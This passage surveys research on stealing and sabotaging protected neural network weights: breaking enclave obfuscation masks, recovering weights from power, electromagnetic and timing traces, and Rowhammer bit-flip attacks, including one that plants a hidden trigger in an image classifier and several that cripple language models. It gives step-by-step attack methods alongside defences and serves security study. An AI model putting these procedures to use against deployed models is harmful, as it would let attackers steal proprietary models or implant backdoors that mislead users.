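The natural defence is to change the columns' directions. Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to every column before scaling and shuffling them. This rank-one noise reduced ArrowMatch to about 10% above the black-box level. In the same year, Xiong, Sun and colleagues, in *LoRO* (2025), also used a public model to break earlier masks, then proposed low-rank noise as the remedy. They reported a relative accuracy of 0.94 for copies stolen from behind their mask, against at least 3.37 for earlier schemes. Inference took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times inside an enclave.

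Wang and colleagues also tried to give ArrowCloak a cryptographic foundation by rewriting the attacker's task as an instance of learning with errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. But this shows only that someone who could solve learning with errors could remove the mask. A proof of security has to show the reverse, that someone who could remove the mask could solve learning with errors. The mask also has much more structure than the random matrices for which cryptographers believe the problem is hard.

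### Removing all four masks at once

In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues broke both low-rank schemes. They first proved that any affordable combination of the four masks, in whatever order, can be written as

$$\tilde W_t = (W + S + L_t)\,D_t\,\Pi_t$$

where $L_t$ is the low-rank noise. An attack on this single form therefore covers every scheme of the family. The index $t$ is there because enclaves replace most of the secret numbers from time to time, to stop attackers from gathering evidence about any one mask. The attacker in this case records at least four differently masked versions of the same matrix. The attack, Collapse, has three stages.

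To align the columns of two versions, the attacker takes $k$ columns from each and computes how many independent directions they span together. If the two sets come from the same $k$ original columns, they span $k + 2r$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of the noise in each version. Each column in the second set that has no counterpart in the first adds another direction. With $k = 32$ and $r = 2$, a perfect match gives 36 and a single wrong column gives 37. The attacker swaps one column at a time to find which columns correspond.

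With $r = 2$, the low-rank noise in two versions together lies along only four directions, out of 768 in BERT-base. The spaces spanned by two separate groups of columns overlap only in these four directions, so the attacker can identify them. The columns have no low-rank noise along the other 764 directions. A second pair of versions has its noise along different directions, so it supplies the missing information about the first four. The attacker then removes the noise completely by solving a small set of linear equations for each column.

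The attacker matches directions against the public model, as in ArrowMatch, to restore the original order. Entries that differ unusually from the public model are probably sparse noise, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Finally, the attacker adjusts the lengths and fine-tunes on at most 1% as much data as the owner used.

On BERT-base, the first stage aligned every column. The second recovered the low-rank noise with a similarity of 99.97%, and the third found more than 99% of the entries with sparse noise. The success of the attack therefore doesn't depend on the final training to cover up earlier failures. The next table gives averages over ten combinations of model and task, with language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and one image transformer:

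| Masks (scheme) | Accuracy from the masked weights directly | Accuracy after Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse noise (NNSplitter) | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| Low-rank noise (LoRO) | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| Scaling (TSQP) | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| Permutation (TransLinkGuard) | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| Permutation, scaling and low-rank noise (ArrowCloak) | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four combined | 39.7% | 90.0% |

An attacker with the unmasked weights reached 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same small data set reached 62.5%. The designers thought their masks were safe because an attacker who uses the masked weights as they are does worse than one who ignores them, as the first column shows.

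Zhou and colleagues point out that changing the secret numbers more often can weaken these schemes, because the second stage of the attack compares versions. Keeping one mask forever doesn't solve the problem either, since permutation and scaling fail even when the attacker has only one version.

### A stronger mask that nobody has yet tried to break

Every stage of Collapse relies on each masked column coming from a single private column. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed two further masks. One makes every visible column a mixture of two or more private columns, and the other mixes the rows as well. The GPU then sees

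$$\tilde W = M_X^{-1}(W + S + L)\,M_W$$

where $M_X$ and $M_W$ are mixing matrices with so few nonzero entries that the enclave can undo them cheaply. One block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds, about the same as with ArrowCloak.

Against this mask, the copies made by Collapse had an average accuracy of 62.2%, almost the same as the black-box level, but results varied by model. For one language model on SST-2, the copy reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% for the black-box attacker, while the image transformer's copy did much worse than the black-box one.

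Zhou and colleagues say they tested the new mask only against the existing version of Collapse, and they don't claim it is secure in general. The result is weak evidence of security, because Collapse looks for unmixed columns and should fail when there are none. ArrowCloak passed the same kind of test in 2025, against an attack designed for older masks, but a new attack broke it a year later. An attacker who adapted Collapse might look for pairs of public columns that explain each visible column. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar concern about GroupCover, an earlier and slower scheme that mixes columns within groups. It groups columns that are close to each other, so the public model may reveal which ones belong together.

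Masks may become unnecessary, because some recent processors, including NVIDIA's, can protect computation on the GPU itself. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) still describes splitting as the mainstream approach, because such hardware isn't widely available and accelerators remain difficult to secure. *SLIM*, a 2026 proposal by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the earlier schemes as either slow or insecure.

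### Hiding a fifth of the weights

An experiment in *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict all this. To speed up computation on encrypted models, the researchers proposed encrypting only some of the weights, because multiplying two encrypted numbers is much slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a visible one. They concluded that they could reveal up to 80% of a CIFAR-10 network's weights with practically no effect on security, which made the multiplications about four times as fast.

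They measured the attacker's advantage, meaning how many percentage points more accurate the attacker's copy is than one made with every weight hidden. These are the averages when the owner hides weights at random, along with all the biases, and the attacker puts zeros in the gaps:

| Share of weights hidden | Advantage, CIFAR-10 network | Advantage, MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden, biases included | 70.5 | 89.2 |
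| 10% | 33.3 | 88.3 |
| 20% | 18.2 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 83.8 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 72.0 |
| 80% | $-0.1$ | 9.6 |

With 20% of the weights hidden, the attacker still had an advantage of 18 points on CIFAR-10, or about 8 if the owner hid the largest weights instead. This advantage disappeared somewhere between 20% and 30%. On the smaller MNIST network, hiding 20% achieved almost nothing and similar protection required hiding about 80%, so the necessary share varied even within this experiment.

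The larger disagreement is with Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker got 92.6% on CIFAR-10 although the enclave hid 20% of the layers. The two attackers knew very different things. Rizomiliotis and colleagues' attacker filled in the hidden weights with zeros, the average of the visible weights, or random numbers. It had too little data to train the copy and did not use a public model, although their problem description allows for an owner who started from one. Zhang's attacker filled in the hidden weights with public weights already close to the private ones, then trained the copy on the target's labels.

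A network gives useless answers when 30% of its weights are replaced with zeros, but this doesn't show how hard the network is to repair. In Zhang's control experiment, a copy of ResNet18 made with the public model and the labels but no private weights reached only 19.9% on CIFAR-10. Adding the visible weights raised this to about 90%, which shows that they were valuable. In the 2022 experiment, the attacker had the visible weights but no way to fill in the missing ones.

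No one has run both attackers on the same network with the same weights hidden, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the public model from the effect of the training data. The 2022 result may hold for a network trained from scratch on private data if the attacker can't obtain even a few hundred labelled examples, but it greatly overstates the protection for a fine-tuned public model.

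## Recovering weights from power and electromagnetic measurements, 2018 to 2026

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, because switching a stored bit between 0 and 1 takes energy. The chip's electric currents also produce a weak electromagnetic field. An attacker with physical access to a device, such as a smart camera or a drone, can record either signal while the device runs a network. A recording of one computation is called a trace. Researchers have used traces to recover weights from microcontrollers and small graphics processors. However, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that they knew of no attack on such devices that had recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth.

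### Guessing one weight at a time

The usual method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on the secret keys of ciphers. It works on networks because a processor can't compute a neuron's weighted sum all at once. In the simplest case, the processor adds one product of a weight and an input at a time to a running sum:

$$z_j = z_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

To find the weight $w_j$, the attacker takes these steps:

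1. Run the device on many known inputs and record a trace for each.
2. For every possible value of $w_j$, calculate what the running sum would be for each input.
3. Predict the power use from the number of ones in the running sum, called its Hamming weight. Alternatively, count the bits that change when the new sum overwrites the old one, which is the Hamming distance.
4. Correlate the predictions with the traces and keep the guess with the highest correlation.
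5. Use that weight to calculate the running sums for the next one.

Suppose the weight is 3, the running sum starts at zero, and the inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The new sums are 3, 9, 15 and 21, or 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101 in binary, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones. The attacker measures a power use of 5.2, 4.9, 8.8 and 7.1 in arbitrary units and compares it with the predictions:

| Guess | Predicted number of ones | Correlation with the measurements |
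|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | $-0.07$ |
| 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.997 |

The guess 6 fits as well as 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many are 1s. The two guesses can give different predictions when the running sum starts at a nonzero value. If it had started at 1, the predictions would have been 1, 2, 1, 3 for a weight of 3 and 3, 3, 5, 4 for a weight of 6.

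The attacker doesn't need the network's outputs, not even the label. But to predict the measurements, the attacker must know the architecture, the inputs, the order in which the software adds the products, and every weight used earlier in the calculation. The attacker therefore works with partial knowledge at every step, using the weights found so far to look for the next one. A wrong weight makes later predictions less accurate.

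### From memory accesses to graphics processors

An early attack, by Hua, Zhang and Suh in 2018, used memory accesses rather than power measurements. It targeted accelerator chips that run image networks and keep their data encrypted in memory. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) explain in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that the attacker can still observe which addresses the chip reads and writes. Some accelerators don't store zero outputs. If the attacker sets all inputs but one to zero, a neuron with weight $w$ on the remaining input $x$ and bias $b$ outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$, which changes between zero and nonzero at $x = -b/w$. The input at which the writes start or stop gives the ratio of the weight to the bias, but neither number by itself.

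A year later, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied correlation analysis to electromagnetic traces in *CSI NN*. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) counts it among the first attacks of this kind on neural networks. The target networks ran on two microcontrollers, and the largest had four hidden layers of 200 neurons. The attack recovered only the leading digits of each weight, which leaves an error below 1%, and did not recover biases.

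*Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) used timing instead of correlations between power and bits. On processors that do floating-point arithmetic in software, the time a multiplication takes depends on the digits of the two numbers. An attacker can therefore identify a weight's leading digits by timing its multiplication by a range of known inputs. ReLU also took different times for positive and negative sums, so the attacker could raise one input until the time changed, which happens at $-b/w$. Hua and colleagues had found the same point from memory accesses.

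In an example with whole-number weights, a neuron with a bias of 108 switched at inputs including 108 and 36. Only one size of bias fitted all the switching points, so the attacker learned the actual weights, $-1$ and $-3$, rather than only ratios.

Graphics processors are harder targets because many threads run at once and their timing varies. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues attacked two small Nvidia graphics processors made for use in devices. They first loaded weights of their choice onto a device of the same type to learn when each weight affects the signal. On the Jetson Nano, recovery took up to 20 million traces and ten days of recording. The same traces can be used to recover every weight, but the analysis took six minutes per weight. At that speed, a million weights would take more than eleven years on one machine, although an attacker can divide the work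 among many.

Recovering each weight on the Jetson Orin Nano took only about 300,000 traces on average, but its processor adds four products of 8-bit numbers in one operation. In most layers, an attacker would therefore have to guess four weights together, from $2^{32}$ combinations, unless three of the four inputs are zero. Horvath and colleagues recovered only the first layer, where each sum involved a single weight.

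### Learning a device's signal in advance

An attacker can learn more from each trace by first measuring how a device's signal varies with known numbers. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recorded 50,000 traces from a microcontroller while it ran 500 sets of random weights. For each possible number of ones in a product's binary form, they estimated the average signal at five moments, along with the noise. They then loaded a fixed network and searched for the weight that made its traces most probable under this statistical model.

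The attack aimed to recover all 32 bits of a floating-point weight, which has about four billion possible values. The search began with 40,001 values spaced 0.0001 apart, refined the best six, and finally compared neighbouring 32-bit numbers. The strongest wrong candidates were the true weight divided by 2, 4, 16 or 256, which differ from it only in the exponent. The attack found the exact weight 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

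This was one weight out of 67, the first in the network, where the attacker chooses the input and the running sum starts at zero. Fillo and colleagues also learned the signal on the same board they later attacked, and another board of the same type might behave a little differently.

| Year | Attack | Device | Network | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hua, Zhang and Suh | Accelerator with encrypted memory | Image networks | Structure, and ratios of weights to biases |
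| 2019 | CSI NN | Two microcontrollers | Up to four hidden layers of 200 neurons | Weights to within about 1%, no biases |
| 2021 | Leaky Nets | Microcontroller | Two-layer digit classifier | All weights and biases: floating-point ones to within 1%, whole-number and binary ones exactly |
| 2023 | BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | EfficientNet-B0, random weights | 9,564 of several million parameters, in two layers |
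| 2023 | BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | EfficientNet-B0, random weights | 316 parameters, in one layer |
| 2026 | Fillo and colleagues | Microcontroller | 67 weights | One weight, exactly |

### A simulated attack on whole networks

Horvath and colleagues expected that deeper layers would not need more traces, because their attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. In November 2026 Qaiss and colleagues, a group that includes three of the BarraCUDA researchers, tested whether the method scales to complete trained networks. They simulated noise-free traces that gave the attacker the exact number of ones or changed bits at every step, which no real measurement could provide. If recovery is difficult even with this information, better measuring equipment can't solve the problem.

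For comparison, they simulated the same kind of attack on AES, a standard cipher. The networks all used 16-bit floating-point numbers and classified CIFAR-10 images. The attacker had to recover the weights one at a time, layer by layer, without correcting earlier mistakes.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, whole key | 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
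| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

For the networks, the last column gives the number of traces after which the copy was as accurate as the original. Recovering the exact weights is much harder, and some weights in the eight-layer network were still wrong after 150,000 traces.

The number of layers affects the difficulty of recovery far more than the number of weights. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but nearly twice as many layers, and ten times as many traces were not enough to recover it. Within VGG-11, approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The attempt on ResNet-18 with 200,000 traces cost more than \$5,000 in computing. The simulation left out the parameters of batch normalisation,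 a rescaling step between layers, which a real attacker would also have to find.

### Rounding makes neighbouring weights look alike

One cause of the difficulty is floating-point rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps about three significant digits, so the gaps between representable numbers grow with their size. Near 0.1, neighbouring weights differ by about 0.00006, and so do their products if the input is 1. But a running sum between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.008, 128 times as large. Both weights therefore usually give the same rounded sum, and only about one trace in 128 could distinguish them.

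Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision. For the first weight in a sum, where only the multiplication rounds, neighbouring values collided on about 25% of inputs. The rate was about 50% for the second weight. For the last weights in long sums it approached 100%, because running sums tend to grow as the processor adds more products. Counting changed bits worked better than counting bits set to 1 because it produced fewer collisions. Ciphers don't have this problem, since they use exact arithmetic and a change in one key bit quickly affects many other bits.

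### Deeper layers see less varied data

The other cause is that a classifier gradually discards the differences between images. If a weight multiplies the same number in every trace, each guess at the weight gives the same prediction for every trace, which leaves nothing to correlate. ReLU makes this worse by turning many values into zeros.

Earlier experiments used untrained networks and random inputs, which hid the problem. When Qaiss and colleagues drew weights at random between $-5$ and 5, as in BarraCUDA, the numbers became too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth layer onwards. With the smaller random weights that training normally starts from, the numbers shrank towards zero. In both cases, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on. It recovered weights from much deeper layers in a trained network, especially when the inputs were ordinary images rather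 than random pixels.

Because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, the attacker can also choose which position to use for recovering each weight. Qaiss and colleagues chose the one with the most varied inputs. This made the attack on VGG-11 possible. With a single fixed position, it failed even with 40,000 traces.

### Why an approximate copy is much cheaper

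Rounding hides a weight's last digits from the attacker, but it also keeps those digits from affecting most of the network's answers. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount and compared the running sums that followed. Within a few steps, more than 80% of the sums were the same as they were without the change. ReLU removes further errors because it sets negative numbers to zero, including slightly wrong ones. The attacker can't recover a weight whose input is always zero, but doesn't need to, because that weight has no effect on the network's answers.

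Larger errors can be easy to find. When all inputs to a neuron are positive or zero, reversing the signs of all its weights hardly affects the correlation. In the eight-layer network, this sign error occurred in the last layer and made the network consistently get one class wrong. The attacker found the error using a few labelled images per class and corrected it by reversing the signs again.

An attacker can also use an incomplete copy by keeping the recovered layers and training the rest on labelled images. In all three networks, recovering more layers reduced the number of images needed for training and increased how often adversarial examples made using the copy fooled the original.

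### The effect of noise

Qaiss and colleagues then added noise and measured its standard deviation in bits. At 4 bits, the attack on the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At 8 bits it took 400,000, and at 16 bits 800,000 were not enough.

To find a realistic level, they simulated the BarraCUDA experiment and increased the noise until the attack was about as accurate as the real one. This gave 850 bits, although a 16-bit running sum can never contain more than 16 ones. At that level they used 12.24 million traces on EfficientNet-B0:

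| Conditions | First layer, weights exactly right | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, true earlier values supplied | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Trained weights, attacker relies on earlier results | 33.9% | 1.7% |

More than ten million traces were thus not enough for even the first layer of a trained network.

The 850-bit figure is an indirect estimate for one graphics processor, and microcontrollers are much quieter. In the experiment by Fillo and colleagues, the noise at the first of the five moments was only two to three times the effect of one bit. The simulated attack still copied an eight-layer network at a higher noise level, 4 bits, so small networks on simple chips may be much more vulnerable. However, the two experiments used different number formats, and Fillo and colleagues tried only one weight.

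### Measuring whether a neuron is on

Coqueret and colleagues ask much less of each trace. They use it only to tell whether a neuron is on or off, and calculate the weights from critical points, as the query attacks on ReLU networks do. Attackers who see only labels have to find such points indirectly, through bends in the decision boundary. With a measurement for each neuron, the search is direct:

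1. Find two inputs for which the neuron is in different states.
2. Search the line between them by repeated halving to locate the critical point.
3. Collect about as many critical points as the neuron has inputs, and solve linear equations for its weights and bias, up to a factor.
4. Compare the neurons' states to find out which signs belong together. This leaves one choice for the whole layer, and only the correct choice makes the equations of the next layer fit.
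5. When all hidden layers are known, train the last layer on the labels that the device returned.

The attacker always knows which neuron a critical point belongs to, so they don't need to sort the points by neuron. They handle neurons that are always on as in cross-layer extraction, where those neurons' weights appear in the next layer's equations.

A defence against timing attacks makes the measurement possible. Maji and colleagues had proposed a version of ReLU that takes the same time for every input. It combines the sum with a mask of all ones if the sum is positive and all zeros if it is negative. The software on Coqueret's microcontroller used this method with 32-bit masks, so a change of sign changes 32 bits at once, which affects the electromagnetic signal. Coqueret and colleagues sorted the traces into two groups by similarity, without needing a second device to learn from.

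| Network | Parameters | Queries | Same label as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.72 million | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetv1 | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4% |

Recovering the largest network took about 39 queries per parameter, compared with about 400,000 in the label-only attack on networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons. The shortened MobileNetv1 also contains convolution and pooling layers, which the label-only attacks had not handled. Between 90% and 99% of the adversarial examples made on the three copies also fooled their targets. Most of the disagreement between copy and target came from the last layer. With the true last layer, the MobileNetv1 copy agreed with its target on 99.6% of images.

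These results assume that every measurement is correct. In a test on 12 neurons, a single trace gave the correct state 85.9% of the time. Each critical point takes about 40 measurements, so at that rate only 0.2% of the points would be correct. A majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy of each measurement to 99.9% and the share of correct points to 96%. The attack on the largest network would then need nearly 900 million traces. For a first-layer neuron with 3,072 inputs, about 120 of the equations would still come from wrong points. Coqueret and colleagues suggest solving many random subsets of the equations to find the wrong ones, but haven't tested this.

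### Countermeasures and their costs

Maji and colleagues measured how making all operations take constant time affected speed and memory use. They replaced floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones. On an 8-bit processor, a group of 25 multiplications and additions then took 25% more clock cycles, 8,541 instead of 6,828. On two 32-bit processors, the same group became faster, falling from 8,406 to 2,258 cycles and from 7,530 to 209, because whole-number additions replaced slow floating-point software. The weights also took up a quarter less memory. This defence stops attacks that rely on timing, but correlation analysis still recovered a weight's sign and size from the protected multiplication.

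Shuffling, which processes neurons or products in a new random order each time, works against both correlation analysis and Coqueret's attack. If a layer has $N$ neurons, the target neuron appears at a given moment in only one trace out of $N$. This reduces the correlation by a factor of about $N$, so the attacker needs about $N^2$ times as many traces, or 4,096 times as many for 64 neurons. Adding up the signal from all $N$ moments can lower this increase to a factor of about $N$.

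Masking splits each number into random parts, so no single part depends on the secret. The device must then compute with every part, which Horvath and colleagues warn may make it too slow for real-time systems. Neither they nor Coqueret and colleagues measured the overhead of masking or shuffling for a network.

A defense that takes less computation is to start the running sum at the neuron's bias instead of zero. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together. For 16-bit numbers between $-5$ and 5, this raises the number of possibilities from 35,330 to about 1.2 billion. It should add almost no computation, since the processor has to add the bias anyway. But it doesn't work for the 8-bit networks on the Jetson Orin Nano, whose biases are in a different number format, or for layers without biases. Shielding the chip or adding electrical noise makes every trace less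 informative. After Horvath and colleagues reported their attack, Nvidia advised users to prevent physical access, which a company can't do once it has sold the device.

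## Memory faults when the weights are partly or wholly unknown, 2019 to 2026

An attacker can cause memory faults without physical access to the hardware by running a program on the same machine. Repeatedly reading certain rows of a memory chip drains charge from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits, an effect known as Rowhammer. An ordinary program can do this to another program's memory, but only in cells that are weak enough to flip.

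SNIFF used faults to calculate secret weights, but most attackers who use faults want to wreck a network with as few bit flips as possible. In 2019 they had to know every parameter to choose the right bits, but by November 2026 they needed to know only the architecture.

### Ranking bits by their gradient

To save memory, owners often quantise a network, which means storing each weight as a small whole number and multiplying it by a step size $\Delta$ that the whole layer shares. With eight bits per weight,

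$$w = \Delta\,(-128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + \dots + 2\,b_1 + b_0)$$

If the stored number is 53, flipping the sign bit $b_7$ turns it into $-75$, while flipping the lowest bit turns it into 52.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million reduced its accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A similar collapse in ResNet-50 took 11 flips.

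They chose the bits by the parameter gradient. A weight is a sum of its bits, each multiplied by a fixed value $v_i$ ($-128$ for the sign bit, $2^i$ for the others), so the gradient for a bit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = v_i\,\Delta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

With $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\partial L/\partial w = -2$, the sign bit of 53 has a gradient of 2.56, so changing it from 0 to 1 should raise the loss by about that much. If $\partial L/\partial w$ were $+2$, the same flip should lower the loss, and the attack would not flip the bit.

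The search runs on the attacker's own copy of the network:

1. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient, measure the loss and undo the flip.
2. Keep the flip that raised the loss most.
3. Recalculate all the gradients and start again.

The attacker needs a few hundred images but not their labels, because the search can use the network's original outputs instead. The attacker also needs all the weights, because backpropagation uses them and the gradients change after every flip. Rakin and colleagues therefore described their attack as white-box.

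*DeepHammer* (2020) searched only among bits that the attacker could flip in the target memory, and *BDFA* (2021) needed no real images. Both still ranked bits by the gradient at the true weights.

### Training a substitute on leaked bits

Rowhammer can also reveal stored bits. Whether a weak cell flips depends on the bits stored next to it, so an attacker who watches a cell in their own memory can infer a neighbouring bit that belongs to the victim. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) used this effect to read part of a network's weights without changing them. They wanted to build a substitute model, both as a copy of the network and as a source of adversarial examples.

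After the longest attacks, which took 10 to 17 days, about 90% of the sign bits had leaked. An attacker who collected the other bits as well had 55 to 63% of the weights complete. Training had to fill the gaps, and the leaked bits entered it through a penalty term:

$$\min_W\; L(W) + \lambda \sum_l \lVert W^l - M^l \rVert$$

Here $L(W)$ is the ordinary loss on the attacker's labelled images, $W^l$ contains the weights of layer $l$, and $M^l$ contains the midpoints of the ranges that the leaked bits allow. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the attacker knows only that the sign bit is 0, the stored number lies between 0 and 127 and the midpoint is 63.5. If the next bit is also 0, the range shrinks to 0 to 63 and the midpoint moves to 31.5. The method ignores a low bit unless the attacker also knows the bits above it, because without them it hardly narrows the range.

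Training keeps fully known weights fixed, clips partly known weights to their ranges, and lets weights without usable bits change freely. The last stage drops the penalty and the clipping.

The attacker had 4,096 labelled CIFAR-10 images, about 8% of the training set, and never saw the target's outputs. In the table, "agreement" again counts matching labels, and "under attack" is the target's accuracy on adversarial examples generated on the copy with PGD.

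| What the attacker knows besides the architecture | ResNet-18: accuracy | Agreement | Under attack | VGG-11: accuracy | Agreement | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7% | 73.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 62.1% |
| About half of the sign bits | 77.0% | 78.2% | 54.8% | 72.8% | 74.0% | 58.3% |
| About 90% of the sign bits | 88.7% | 90.6% | 2.2% | 79.8% | 80.4% | 26.4% |
| The same and the other leaked bits | 89.2% | 90.6% | 1.9% | 84.7% | 86.6% | 17.2% |
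| Every parameter | 93.2% | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 100% | 4.6% |

The sign bits are only an eighth of the stored bits, but knowing 90% of them made attacks on ResNet-18 nearly as strong as white-box attacks. Using the other bits as well added almost nothing for ResNet-18 but helped more with VGG-11, which has about twelve times as many weights. When only half of the sign bits had leaked, using the other bits made the ResNet-18 copy slightly worse (75.9% instead of 77.0%). Rakin and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which they say constrains the weights too strictly when so little information has leaked.

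A copy that closely matched its target did not always produce a strong attack. On a set of traffic signs, the copy agreed with its target on 98.8% of images, but the target's accuracy under attack was 39 points higher than under a white-box attack. The researchers attributed this to the larger images.

### Choosing flips in a partly known network

Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2024), in *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*, tested an attack in which the attacker reads most of a network's bits, fills in the rest at random, and runs the 2019 gradient search on the result. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, 100 flips lowered accuracy by at most two points, even when the attacker had recovered 90% of the network.

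The B3FA attack uses no gradient and no images. It first fills in the unread bits, assuming that most weights are close to zero. Suppose the attacker has read `0?1?0??1`. The sign bit is 0, so the number is positive, and filling the gaps with zeros gives the smallest possible value, 33. If the sign bit were 1, filling them with ones would give the value closest to zero, $-9$. If the sign bit were missing, B3FA would choose $-9$ because it is closer to zero than 33.

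B3FA then ranks the filters, the small groups of weights that a convolutional layer applies across the image. A filter's score is the length of its weight vector divided by the number of weights. B3FA flips the sign bit of the largest weight in the highest-scoring filter, recalculates the score and repeats. In this number format, the flip turns 120 into $-8$, which almost removes the weight. The idea comes from research on pruning, where engineers remove small weights because the network can do without them.

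All the results below are for CIFAR-100, where the intact MobileNetV2 had an accuracy of 70% and the intact ResNet-50 76%:

| Attack | Network | Share recovered | Flips | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3FA | MobileNetV2 | 80% | 20 | 9% |
| B3FA | MobileNetV2 | 60% | 20 | 50% |
| B3FA | MobileNetV2 | 60% | 100 | About 8% |
| B3FA | ResNet-50 | 90% | 20 | About 32% |
| B3FA | ResNet-50 | 60% | 100 | About 40% |
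| Gradient search | ResNet-50 | 90% | 100 | At least 74% |

The last row probably exaggerates how badly gradients fail. Random filling produces many large weights that the true network does not have, and Ghavami and colleagues didn't run the gradient search on a network filled in by their own, better method. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure comes from poor guesses at the weights and how much from relying on gradients.

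### Working from a public model

An attacker may also know part of a network because its owner built it on a public one. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Tossing in the Dark*, attacked image classifiers made of a public encoder and a private part that turns the encoder's features into an answer. They trained a substitute for the private part on labels the classifier returned, then looked for bit flips in the encoder.

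The attackers wanted the model to give an answer of their choosing whenever an image contained a certain pattern, and to work normally otherwise. An average of 48 flips produced the chosen answer on 89.9% of images with the pattern and lowered accuracy on the rest by 3.1%. The attack required a small data set resembling the private training data.

Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, search a public language model for vulnerable bit positions and flip the bits at the same positions in a victim model of the same design. They pick the layer that most changes the spread of the numbers passing through it. In that layer, they look for large weights that multiply large inputs. In a 4-bit Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, one flip reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, from 39.5% to 23.5%. A Mistral model took 24 flips.

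They expect the positions to stay the same after fine-tuning. Their main experiments don't test this, because they varied the task but searched and attacked the same public models.

### Sign bits without data

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, dropped the data and the search but kept access to the weights. Their attack flips the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers. A short calculation shows why size is a reasonable guide. Changing a weight from $\theta$ to $-\theta$ moves it by $-2\theta$. After training, the gradient is close to zero, so the curvature term dominates the change in the loss:

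$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12\,(-2\theta)^2 H = 2\,\theta^2 H$$

where $H$ is the second derivative of the loss for that weight. If $H$ is similar throughout a layer, the largest weights do the most damage. Errors in early layers also pass through everything that follows. Rakin, He and Fan had seen this in a VGG-16 network, where 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10% and 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%.

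On an 8-bit ResNet-50, eight flips removed 99.7% of the accuracy. A version of the attack that also uses one forward and backward pass on a random input needed only one flip. In the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, two flips reduced accuracy on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to zero, and the model kept repeating the same sentence. With 27 random sign flips instead, it still scored 70%.

### The few numbers that stay in high precision

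All these attacks look for particular weights. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) noticed that quantised networks keep some parameters at higher precision. Image networks usually store their biases as 32-bit integers, and language models keep the weights of their normalisation layers in floating point. These arrays are so small that compressing them would save little memory, and rounding them would hurt accuracy.

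The extra bits let a single flip do far more damage. Suppose a layer's weights have a step of 0.01 and its inputs a step of 0.02. The layer adds the bias to products of the two, so the bias has a step of $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$. Flipping the sign bit of a weight changes that weight by 1.28. Flipping bit 16 of the bias changes it by 13, and flipping bit 30 changes it by more than 200,000. The layer clips its output to the 8-bit range, but the neuron's output is then at the end of that range for every input, so it carries no information.

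The bias's previous value affects the direction of the change but not its size. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know that value, and in this example about half of the 32 positions are high enough to do serious harm.

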